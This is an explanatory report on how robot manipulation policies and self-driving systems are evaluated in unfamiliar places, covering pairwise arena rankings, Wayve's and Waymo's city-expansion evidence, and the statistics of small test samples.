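An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and identifies them only by internet address. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs the policies one after the other from matching starting positions. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which was better and explains why. Conditions have to match only within a pair, so the next comparison can use a different room, objects and task.

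The Bradley–Terry model is the standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If A's ability is higher by 1, A should win 73% of comparisons. The model treats all tasks alike, although a very easy or very hard task shows little about which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added groups of tasks to the model, each with a difficulty and an adjustment for policies that are unusually good or bad at it. The fitting procedure infers all of these from the preferences.

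Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons between seven policies and used them to rank the policies. To check this ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and Atreya and colleagues ranked all seven by average progress. The pairwise ranking matched this reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with a fixed set of 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good match.

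The check somewhat favours the pairwise method, because the reference ranking shares its tasks and scenes, and some of its rollouts, with that method but not with the conventional test. Still, if policies rank differently on 17 standard tasks than on several hundred freely chosen ones, a developer's small test suite is a doubtful guide to which policy will do best elsewhere.

Freely chosen tasks make it hard to explain why a policy failed. Atreya and colleagues note that their design is poorly suited to experiments that change only one condition. Altered simulations are good for such experiments. A ranking also only compares policies with each other, so the best one may still fail most of the time.

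### Eight systems at 124 sites

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to more places and more kinds of robot, and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 comparisons, each with its own task, at 124 sites in Singapore, Malaysia and China. The sites included homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories.

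Five of the eight systems were vision-language-action models, each in a version trained on a general dataset for the robot being used, without demonstrations of the test task. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, were general-purpose AI models with no additional training for the robots. They received camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and output target joint positions.

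The rating model uses each system's successes and failures as well as the pairing. A system p has an ability θ_p, a task t has a difficulty β_t, and the model is

probability of success = σ(θ_p − β_t)

Suppose system A has an ability of 0 and system B an ability of 1. On a task of difficulty 2, A succeeds 12% of the time and B 27%. On a task of difficulty 5, A succeeds 0.7% of the time and B 1.8%, so both will almost certainly fail and we learn little about which is better. The model lowers its estimate of a task's difficulty if both systems succeed and raises it if both fail.

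Two attempts are too few to estimate a task's difficulty, so the model also uses the operator's rating of it from 1 to 10. The model starts from the typical difficulty for that rating and adjusts it based on the results. Nguyen and colleagues publish the systems' abilities on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success on any given task by ten. If one system succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a system rated 400 points higher should succeed about 34% of the time.

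This model gives each system a single level of ability for each type of robot, so a system that beats another at one task should beat it at every task on that type of robot. Atreya and colleagues allowed for specialists, which are better at some tasks but not others, and the fine-tuning results below suggest that specialists are common.

Absolute performance was low. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth, and no system succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any category. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks the operators rated from 1 to 4 for difficulty, but 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6% to 3.5%, so on the hardest tasks the robots usually failed near the beginning. The operators recorded their ratings along with the results, so watching both systems fail may have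 led them to rate a task as harder.

The general-purpose models did at least as well overall as the specialised ones. In 901 head-to-head comparisons, the general model made more progress in 394 and the specialised model in 265, with 242 ties. The general models' average advantage was 5.3 percentage points, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead by 12.1 and GPT-6 Astra by 11.0, but Grok 4.7 behind by 7.5. This fits the simulated results, where general models did well on tasks at which policies trained on demonstrations failed. However, the general models act much more slowly, because each movement requires a call to a remote model.

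Ranking systems also takes more comparisons when success rates are low. If two systems each succeed in 10% of attempts, both fail in at least 80% of their comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues found that 1,123 randomly chosen comparisons ordered an average of 90% of the pairs of systems the same way as the full data, and that reaching 95% took 4,755. Those 4,755 comparisons are 83% of the full data, so the 95% agreement is weak evidence of how a fresh set of trials would turn out.

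In another, more demanding test, they split the sites at random into two groups and ranked the systems separately in each. For the Franka arm and for YAM, a two-armed robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For SO-101, a cheap single arm, the figure was 59%, compared with 50% expected from random rankings. The SO-101 ranking therefore depends heavily on which sites were in the test.

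### Rankings that change after fine-tuning

Nguyen and colleagues also fine-tuned the five vision-language-action models on 20 tasks, with 100 demonstrations for each. They collected the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot, so this is an in-domain test. The table gives the average success rate over five tasks for each robot, with 25 attempts per task. (The operators stopped two series early for safety, and the missing attempts count as failures.)

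| | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

Average success rates hide large differences between tasks. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every attempt but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 placed the marker in 88% of attempts but never opened the drawer.

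The ranking of the models changes from robot to robot. Kendall's W measures the agreement between several rankings and is 1 if they are identical. When the models are ranked by progress score on each of the four robots, W is 0.24. Four unrelated rankings would average 0.25, so performance on one robot seems not to predict performance on the others. But much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which no model completed a task and the ranking depends on small differences in partial progress. Without the humanoid, W is 0.51, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. The disagreement isn't necessarily due to the robots' bodies, because each robot also had its own tasks and rooms.

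Fine-tuning also changed the models' ranking. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five without fine-tuning and first with it, while G0.5 fell from second to fifth. On YAM, π0.5 rose from fourth to first. So a company that plans to collect demonstrations at its own site needs more than zero-shot rank to choose a model. But with only five models, and different tasks in the two kinds of trial, these reversals don't establish that zero-shot ability and ease of fine-tuning are unrelated.

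### A small transfer loss and a low success rate

The results for π0.5 seem at first to conflict. Black and colleagues found that it did about as well in new homes as a version trained in those homes. In *RoboColosseum*, however, it was among the weaker specialised models, and no model tested worked reliably.

The first result is a difference between two models, while the second is a level of success. A transfer loss near zero means only that local training would not have helped, so it can occur at any level of success. The studies also scored their robots differently, since the household robot got credit for every dish it moved, while the 13% counts only tasks that a robot finished.

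The tasks differed even more. The household robot did four chores that were in its training data, whereas the operators in the later study invented their own tasks on the spot. Suppose a robot completes 80% of practised chores and 10% of unpractised tasks, both in homes from its training data and in new ones. A test made up of unpractised tasks would give a success rate of 10%, even though moving to a new home has no effect on the robot's performance.

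The two tests also used different models. Physical Intelligence's household version was trained on 400 hours of data from the company's own mobile robots. The versions in the later study ran on other robots and were trained on public datasets from those robots. The version for the Franka arm was trained on DROID, as was the version that picked up objects in only 25% of attempts in the test by Cui and colleagues.

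The fine-tuning results support this explanation, because π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of attempts on the Franka arm after training on demonstrations of the tasks. Those demonstrations also came from the test site, so the improvement could come from familiarity with the task or the room. Cui and colleagues' three skills worked well in new rooms, while in Wang and colleagues' simulated humanoid tests, the best policy dropped 55 points on new tasks in familiar scenes. Both results suggest that the unfamiliar tasks lowered performance more than the unfamiliar room did. Running the fine-tuned models on the same 20 tasks in other buildings would isolate the effect of the room.

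## Driving systems entering new cities

Companies entering a new city usually start with a human behind the wheel, because a car that fails on a public road often can't try again, as most robots can after failing in an unfamiliar kitchen. When a company says that its system drives in a city, it may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The system may have driven there without any data from the city, it may have driven there after some local training, or it may carry passengers safely with nobody at the wheel.

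### Ninety cities in ninety days

Wayve, a London company, makes one of the most ambitious zero-shot claims. It trains a single driving network on data from many countries and does not use detailed maps. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, under human supervision and without retraining.

Wayve's own test cars had never driven in 62% of the 90 cities on the tour, but the training data included a small amount from carmakers or other partners for most of these (47% of the 90). Only 14%, or about 13 cities, had contributed no training data. Under the strict definition from Kirk and colleagues, the tour was a zero-shot test in those 13 cities and an in-domain test in the other 77.

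Whether a city counts as having no prior data depends on where its boundary is drawn. Slides by Fabris about the tour give Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of such cities. Minato is presumably the ward of central Tokyo that has its own city government. Tokyo is one of four places where Wayve's own cars collect training data, along with London, Stuttgart and the San Francisco Bay Area. If Minato is that ward, the model had no training data from its streets but probably had plenty from elsewhere in Tokyo, so Varese is a stronger test of generalisation to a new city.

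In February 2026, Wayve (2026) said in a funding announcement that it had driven "zero-shot" in over 500 cities within a year. Here the term means that Wayve did no fine-tuning for a particular city. The general training data came from more than 70 countries, and a model could meet this definition even if that data included a thousand hours of driving in the city in question. Some of the data come from partners' delivery vans, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, and vans on their rounds can cover many of a city's streets.

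For the first 90 cities, Wayve reports more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, about half of it in dense urban areas. It doesn't report how often the supervisors took over, in the 13 new cities or anywhere else. The tour therefore shows only that the model could drive in these places with a human ready to take over.

### How much local data helped

Wayve has published more about its move to the United States, which began in October 2024. The model had learned to drive in Britain, and Wayve first tested it on American roads with no American training data. It then added 500 hours of local data, collected over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* relays the results as multiples of the first American test:

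| Model and test | Performance (first US test = 1) |
|---|---|
| No US data, tested in the US | 1 |
| 100 hours of US data, tested in the US | 5 |
| 500 hours of US data, tested in the US | 40 |
| UK and US data, first test in Germany | 3 |

(The article's wording leaves open whether the 40 is measured from the first test or from a later one. The table assumes the first.)

Neither the article nor the press release, reprinted in Automotive World as *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, names the measure behind these multiples. If it was distance between interventions, the model might have improved from 1 kilometre to 40, or from 100 to 4,000. In the first case, the car would still need constant attention. The press release says only that the final American performance was "approaching" the British level.

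The multiples allow a rough estimate of transfer loss. If Wayve's measure is the inverse of an error rate, the model's error rate in the first American test was about 40 times the final version's, so 500 hours of local driving removed nearly all of the errors. Wayve's evidence for fast adaptation is also evidence that zero-shot transfer from Britain to America was poor.

The German result may show that diverse training data improve transfer, as Wayve suggests. But the British model had to switch to driving on the right in America, while the model tested in Germany had already learned to do so, and this difference could account for much of the threefold improvement. On the same scale, the German score was also lower than the American score after 100 hours of local data, and less than a tenth of the American score after 500 hours.

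Wayve's system next entered Japan, where it completed its first drives on the first day. UKTN (2025) reports that a month of local data doubled the system's performance on an internal metric. EVMagz adds that local recordings made up 1% of the data at that stage and 2% after three months, when performance had risen by 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain.

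A few recordings from Japan are unlikely to explain all of these gains, since performance in Britain also became 2.5 times as good. If other changes improved the model by that factor everywhere, the local data accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.5 in Japan's 3.75-fold improvement. This calculation assumes that all four figures compare against the same earlier model, which the article doesn't make clear.

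### When a human can step in

An intervention, also called a disengagement, occurs when a human takes over from the driving system. Companies often summarise a test by dividing the distance driven by the number of interventions. The result depends on the route as well as the system. Suppose a car needs one intervention per 100 kilometres on motorways and one per 10 kilometres on city streets. It would average 53 kilometres between interventions on a route that is 90% motorway, but only 11 on a route that is 90% city streets.

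The intervention rate also depends on the human supervisor. Suppose that in 1,000 kilometres a system makes 10 dangerous mistakes and hesitates harmlessly 40 times. A nervous supervisor who takes over every time records one intervention per 20 kilometres, while a relaxed one who takes over only for the dangerous mistakes records one per 100. Replaying each case in a simulator can help show what the car would have done without the intervention, but the accuracy of the result is limited by how well the simulator models other road users.

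Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes a reporter's demonstration ride in Detroit, on a 20-minute route that Wayve had planned in advance. The car correctly waited for a cyclist who was about to cross. Later it stopped at a junction where a construction worker was gesturing at it, and the safety operator gestured back and took the controls. Because the operator intervened, it is unclear whether the car had misread the worker or was waiting until the way was clear.

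Crashes are less open to interpretation, but they are too rare to measure on a tour of this size. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours of driving is 250,000 miles. Human drivers in the American cities served by the robotaxi company Waymo have about one injury crash in that distance, so a tour without any crashes would be unremarkable even without supervision. If the 13 cities without training data got a proportional share of the hours, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.14 injury crashes across all of them.

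Wayve's first public ride service doesn't test transfer either, because it runs in London, where Wayve has its headquarters and collects training data. Wayve and Uber began offering rides there on 3 September 2026. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that a licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and that Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. Wayve has driven in 500 cities, and for safety it makes sense to start commercial service in the one it knows best, with a driver aboard.

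The London service could still produce better evidence than the demonstrations because passengers, rather than the company, choose the destinations. According to Wayve (2026), they can travel anywhere in London except to and from the airports. However, Uber's software decides which requests go to a Wayve car, so the selection of trips may still favour the system. An intervention rate from these trips would be a useful baseline for the same system in a city it hasn't seen.

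### What Waymo does before opening a city

Waymo runs driverless cars in 15 American metropolitan areas and prepares for each area separately. According to a *60 Minutes* post reproduced by Gondola, Waymo builds a detailed 3D map of a new area before operating there. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, writes that the steps include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

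Waymo is now adapting its driving system to Tokyo. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo details supervised autonomous robo-taxi trials in Tokyo* reports that crew members from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu operate the cars during this adaptation, and that Waymo is also testing locally and validating safety. Waymo itself describes "teaching" its technology the nuances of Tokyo's streets.

Waymo's published crash rates cover only "rider-only" miles, driven with no human driver, which begin after this preparation. They therefore exclude any mistakes the system made under supervision when it first arrived. They also exclude any cities that Waymo tested and decided not to open.

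### Crash rates against local drivers

Waymo publishes these rates by city, next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, per million miles, up to March 2026:

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
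| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |

(San Francisco's mileage is for the whole Bay Area.)

Waymo's crash rate is almost the same in Los Angeles and Atlanta, but it is 62% below the human rate in Los Angeles and 86% below it in Atlanta, because the human rates differ so much. The human rate is a baseline here, much like the constant-velocity rule in forecasting. It depends partly on how difficult each city is to drive in, but also on how people there drive and how many of their crashes are reported to the police.

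Waymo's injury crash rate is 63% higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but the difference could be due to chance. Waymo has driven less in Atlanta than anywhere else in this table, and 0.93 crashes per million miles over 5.4 million miles is only about five crashes. The standard 95% interval for five events gives a rate between 0.30 and 2.17. This range includes the Phoenix rate, so five crashes are too few to establish that Waymo does worse in the less familiar city. They are enough to establish that Waymo has fewer injury crashes in Atlanta than human drivers do, because the human rate there is far above the interval.

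The data on serious injuries in the newer cities are weaker still. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta because it has had no serious-injury crashes there. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance, so a system exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of having none.

The comparison also needs correcting because companies must report minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. Human injury crashes are underreported too, so Waymo assumes that 32% of them are missing and raises the human rate by about 47%. Without this correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day. None of the cities it served at the time has significant snow, so the figures don't cover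 driving in those conditions.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, supports the general result. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

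The institute's results for individual cities differ more from Waymo's. It found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% below the human rate in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where service had only just begun. Of these figures, the Austin result comes closest to measuring performance soon after arrival. Comparing it with Waymo's later 79% figure doesn't show that the system improved with experience, because the institute also counted crashes without injuries and says its Austin sample was small.

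Nobody can repeat this analysis for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless miles. A company with three crashes in a new city could be far safer or far more dangerous than Waymo, depending on whether its cars drove ten million miles or ten thousand. Researchers and some members of Congress have long complained about the missing mileage data, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

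These figures also can't be assumed to hold in a city where Waymo hasn't launched. On a page for readers in London, Waymo advertises 82% fewer injury crashes and states that the figure is for its American cities. The figure is a reason to trust how the company prepares a city, but it doesn't measure how its cars drive in London.

### School buses, roadworks and floods

Crash rates can also miss serious mistakes that cause no crash. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Austin school district then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo subsequently recalled 3,067 vehicles. It told the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, that cars that had stopped for a bus would sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still on or its stop sign was still out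 (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Waymo's school bus violations in Austin are not clear evidence of a failure to adapt to the city, because school buses with flashing lights are common across the United States, including in the states where Waymo had driven for years. So many cases may come from Austin partly because the school district there was tracking and reporting violations. The bus in one case had cameras for filming vehicles that ignore its stop signs. A city without such cameras could have the same problem but no record of it.

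In January 2026, a driverless car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus. A driverless car's record therefore depends partly on its remote assistants' answers.

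The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the recall's software update had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents took place after Waymo had installed it. Those incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after the update was much longer than the part of the school year before it. To measure the effect, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

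Other failures happened in places that Waymo knew well. In June 2026, the company recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) places the incidents in San Francisco and Phoenix, the two areas where Waymo has driven the most.

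In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of the month, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

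The crash comparison would reflect almost none of this. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents near San Francisco involved no collisions, and the human crash rates it uses for comparison exclude freeways anyway.

In simulation, Gerstenecker and colleagues found the same weakness with unfamiliar events on familiar roads. A detailed map and years of local driving help with permanent features such as lanes and junctions, but they help less with a flood or a ramp that closed last night. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. Such events are more common in some cities than in others, so expanding to new cities changes how often a company's cars meet them. But the whole fleet shares the defective software, so a flood in a familiar city would have exposed the defect too.

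### What a checkable claim would include

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, makes a zero-shot claim with stricter terms than Wayve's, although it concerns a new vehicle and not a new city. Waabi says that a system trained to drive one make of truck drove another with no new data or fine-tuning, and without human intervention from the first mile. These terms cover both training data and interventions. To check such a claim for a city, an outsider would also need to know how the company chose the test and what the result would have been with local data. A company would have to publish:

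- **The data.** Hours of training data from the city and its surroundings, from every source, including partners and web video. A map of the nearest recordings would settle cases like Minato.
- **The model.** The version that drove, fixed before the first trip, along with any map, speed setting or local rule that engineers added by hand. If the company tried several versions in the city and reported the best, it should say so.
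- **The routes.** How it chose them, and every trip it attempted, including those it abandoned. Letting outsiders pick the destinations, as Atreya and colleagues let evaluators pick robot tasks, would be better still.
- **The interventions.** The instructions to the safety drivers, and the number of interventions and miles on each type of road, with a judgement of what would have happened otherwise.
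- **Two comparisons.** The same model's results on similar roads in its home city, for the source-to-target drop, and the results of a version with local training data on the same routes, for the transfer loss.

Wayve has evidently compared a model without local data to one with 500 hours of it in America, but its press release gives only the ratio of the two results and doesn't name the measure. With the measure and both values, readers could estimate the transfer loss for one country. Repeating the comparison in the 13 cities that had contributed no data would take more work, because Wayve would have to collect recordings in each city and then return to test the cars again.

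## What a few test domains can establish

A test in thirteen cities would be large for this field, where many of the results so far come from one to eight new places. Any such result depends on which places the testers picked, as well as on how the attempts went in each.

### Three sites and 150 trials

Suppose a robot attempts a task 50 times at each of three sites and succeeds 27, 35 and 43 times, which is 70% of its 150 attempts. A buyer wants to know the robot's success rate across all the sites where people might use it, and that rate could be quite different from 70%.

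If the testers picked the sites at random, the average over k sites with m trials at each has a variance of

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(km)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the true success rate across sites, and σ_w² is the variance of a single trial within a site. Running more trials at the same sites shrinks only the second term.

The three observed rates (54%, 70% and 86%) have a standard deviation of 16 points, or about 15 points between sites after removing the part due to chance. The first term is then 0.15²/3, or 0.0075. The variance of a single trial is about 0.19, so the second term is 0.19/150, or about 0.0013. Differences between the sites therefore add about six times as much variance as chance in individual trials.

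Pooling all 150 trials and ignoring the sites gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points. Treating the three sites as the sample gives about ±40, so the robot's success rate over all sites could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Part of this width comes from estimating the spread between sites from only three of them, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from the usual 1.96 to 4.3. If earlier tests had established a spread of 15 points, the interval would be ±18.

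With the same spread, other test plans would give these intervals:

| Sites | Trials at each | Total trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | ±40 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | ±37 |
| 10 | 15 | 150 | ±13 |
| 30 | 5 | 150 | ±9 |
| 150 | 1 | 150 | ±7 |

Running a hundred times as many trials at the same three sites would barely narrow the interval, but spreading the original 150 over ten sites would narrow it by two thirds. The pooled figure of ±7 is correct only for the last plan, which runs every trial at a different site.

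Moving a robot to a new site uses more of the budget than running another trial, so it makes sense to run several trials at each site. If setting up at a new site uses as much of a fixed budget as 20 trials, the estimate in this example is most precise with about 13 trials per site.

With two sites, the multiplier rises to 12.7. Assran and colleagues tested their planner in two laboratories. If a robot succeeded 60% of the time in one laboratory and 80% in the other, the interval around the average would be ±127 points, which covers every possible success rate. A single test domain, such as CARLA's Town 2, gives no estimate of the spread across domains. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* used eight new places, where success rates had standard deviations of 10 to 19 points. Treating those places as the sample gives intervals of roughly ±8 to ±16 points.

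All these figures are valid only if the testers drew the sites at random. If they chose sites that were convenient or likely to go well, the average could be too high, and no formula gives the size of the error.

Failure at one site is enough to refute a claim that a system works everywhere, as Gerstenecker and colleagues showed for several driving models using painted walls. Comparing two policies is also easier than estimating how often either succeeds, because policies that run at the same sites face the same difficulties. Even so, if two policies were equally good, one would beat the other at all of three sites a quarter of the time, and it takes six sites to bring that chance below one in 20. A policy that worked well at all three sites could still fail at up to 63% of sites in general, because a policy with that failure rate would succeed at three randomly chosen sites 5% of the time.

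### When the claim is about objects

The same reasoning applies to objects. If a robot tries to pick up 20 new objects five times each, it makes 100 attempts, but the sample size for a claim about unseen objects in general is 20. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a review of 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands, Abuelsamen (2026) calculates that testing 20 objects gives an interval of about ±20 percentage points on the success rate, and that narrowing it to ±10 takes about 93 objects.

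These are worst-case figures because they treat each object as a single pass or fail, which is accurate only if the robot always succeeds with some objects and always fails with the rest. If all the objects were equally hard, 100 attempts would give a margin of error of ±10 points regardless of the number of objects. Most tests probably fall between these two cases, and a reader can tell where only if the results include a success rate for each object.

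About 40 of the 113 papers report how many unseen objects they used. Half of those used ten or fewer, for which the same formula gives ±26 points, and only seven used 93 or more. Of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment, 19 don't report how many trials they ran. Abuelsamen warns that the review's extraction missed some numbers that the papers contain, so reporting is somewhat better than these counts suggest.

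The right unit to count depends on the claim. Cui and colleagues' 250 attempts at picking things up covered 25 objects in five scenes, which gives a sample of 25 for claims about new objects and five for claims about new rooms.

### How much ten trials can show

The number of trials still matters when the claim concerns one task in one place. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) report in *RoboLab* that ten trials of a single task give a 95% interval of about ±30 points when the success rate is near 50% and ±19 when it is near 90%. A hundred trials narrow these intervals to about ±10 and ±6. The researchers ran ten trials on each of the benchmark's 120 simulated tasks, so they advise against drawing conclusions about single tasks from their results.

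The average over all the tasks is much more precise. On this benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 trials. The interval would be about ±2.5 points if every task were equally hard, and about ±8 points if the policy always passed some tasks and always failed the others, because the effective sample size would then be 120 tasks rather than 1,200 trials. Even the wider interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample of household tasks, but people selected these 120 by hand.

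The sample is even smaller when the claim is about the benchmark itself. Yang and colleagues found that RoboLab ranked policies in the same order as RoboArena, the comparison on real robots by Atreya and colleagues (a rank correlation of 1.00), but only four policies had scores on both. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

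Ten is also the most common number of trials per condition in the papers on robot hands. A team at the Toyota Research Institute warned in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) of a significant risk that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". They ran 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition on real robots, and 200 in simulation. The people running the robots didn't know which policy they were testing.

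Fifty trials are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Abuelsamen calculates that a test with 20 trials per policy can't distinguish success rates of 50% and 70%. Detecting that gap four times out of five takes about 93 trials per policy. If both policies are tested from the same starting positions and only one succeeds in 30% of pairs, 57 pairs are enough. Tests that alter one factor at a time face a similar problem. If a new camera angle lowers success from 50% to 30%, with 40 trials in each condition, the confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.34 to 1.06, a range that includes 1, or no effect.

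A benchmark that compares 12 methods on seven measures has 84 confidence intervals. If each has a 5% chance of missing the true value, about four will miss it, and a reader who looks for the most surprising results will tend to find those four.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

Many evaluators watch the results come in and stop once one policy looks clearly better, which raises the false positive rate of an ordinary statistical test. If the evaluator checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first positive one, a 5% false positive rate rises to about 14%.

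Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, offer a test that allows a check after every trial. The evaluator runs the old and the new policy once each and scores both from 0 to 1. The evidence starts at 1, and each pair of scores multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (new score − old score)

The number ξ lies between 0 and 1, and the procedure sets it using only earlier trials. When the evidence reaches 20, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better.

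The evidence grows and shrinks like a gambler's money, with ξ as the share staked on each bet. If the new policy is no better than the old one, every bet is fair or unfavourable. A gambler who starts with £1 and makes only such bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching £20. Declaring the new policy better only when the evidence reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-positive rate to at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks the results. If ξ stays at 0.5, and the new policy completes the task every time while the old one makes no progress, each pair of trials multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so it passes 20 after eight pairs.

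On existing robot data, this test needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance. It also needed up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests based only on success or failure, because partial credit distinguishes policies in fewer trials. According to Abuelsamen, one difference between policies took 80 trials to establish from successes and failures, but only 18 with a graded score.

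The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions the claim is about. If all of them take place in one laboratory, the test can show that the new policy is better in that laboratory. To support a claim about new rooms, each pair of trials would need a new room.

### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials are easy to run, but simulators have errors. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors by running a few scenes both in simulation and in the real world. They average the simulated results over all the scenes, then add the average of the real result minus the simulated result in the scenes that have both.

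Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The testers pick 40 of these at random and set them up with a real robot. In these 40 scenes, the simulated robot succeeds 75% of the time and the real one 60%. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 15 points, and subtracting this from 80% gives an estimate of 65%. The 40 real trials alone would have given 60%, because those scenes happened to be slightly harder than average.

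The method can correct a simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount, but it works badly when the simulator's errors are unpredictable, because the correction then varies a lot from scene to scene. If the real and simulated robots each succeed about half the time, simulation helps only when their outcomes differ in fewer than about a quarter of the scenes. In the example of 6 and 47 successes, the correction would vary more than the real results do, so adding the simulated trials would make the estimate less precise. With a standard physics simulator, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials.

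Their intervals are valid only if the testers draw the scenes independently from the range of conditions the claim covers. A thousand simulated scenes set in copies of three kitchens sample only three kitchens. A simulator with many kitchens could cover more, but the real trials that check it would have to take place in a random sample of those kitchens.

### What counts as unseen

Even a correct interval can mislead if the test domains are less new than claimed. In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained policies inside a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image after each action and here also supplies the reward. They report that this raised success in "out-of-domain" scenes by 37.5 points compared with training in a physics simulator.

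The paper's main text describes those scenes as containing both unseen objects and new combinations of seen objects and containers, but the supplement describes only new combinations. For example, a policy trains on putting a lemon on a plate and a peach in a bowl, and is then tested on putting the lemon in the bowl and the peach on the plate.

The way the scenes were built makes the supplement's account easier to believe. The 80 scenes combine each of 20 objects with two containers and two tables, so each object appears in four scenes. Sixteen scenes were held out for testing. If they were chosen at random, there was only about a 2% chance that any object was missing from the training scenes. Testing on unseen objects would have required deliberately holding out all four scenes that contain an object.

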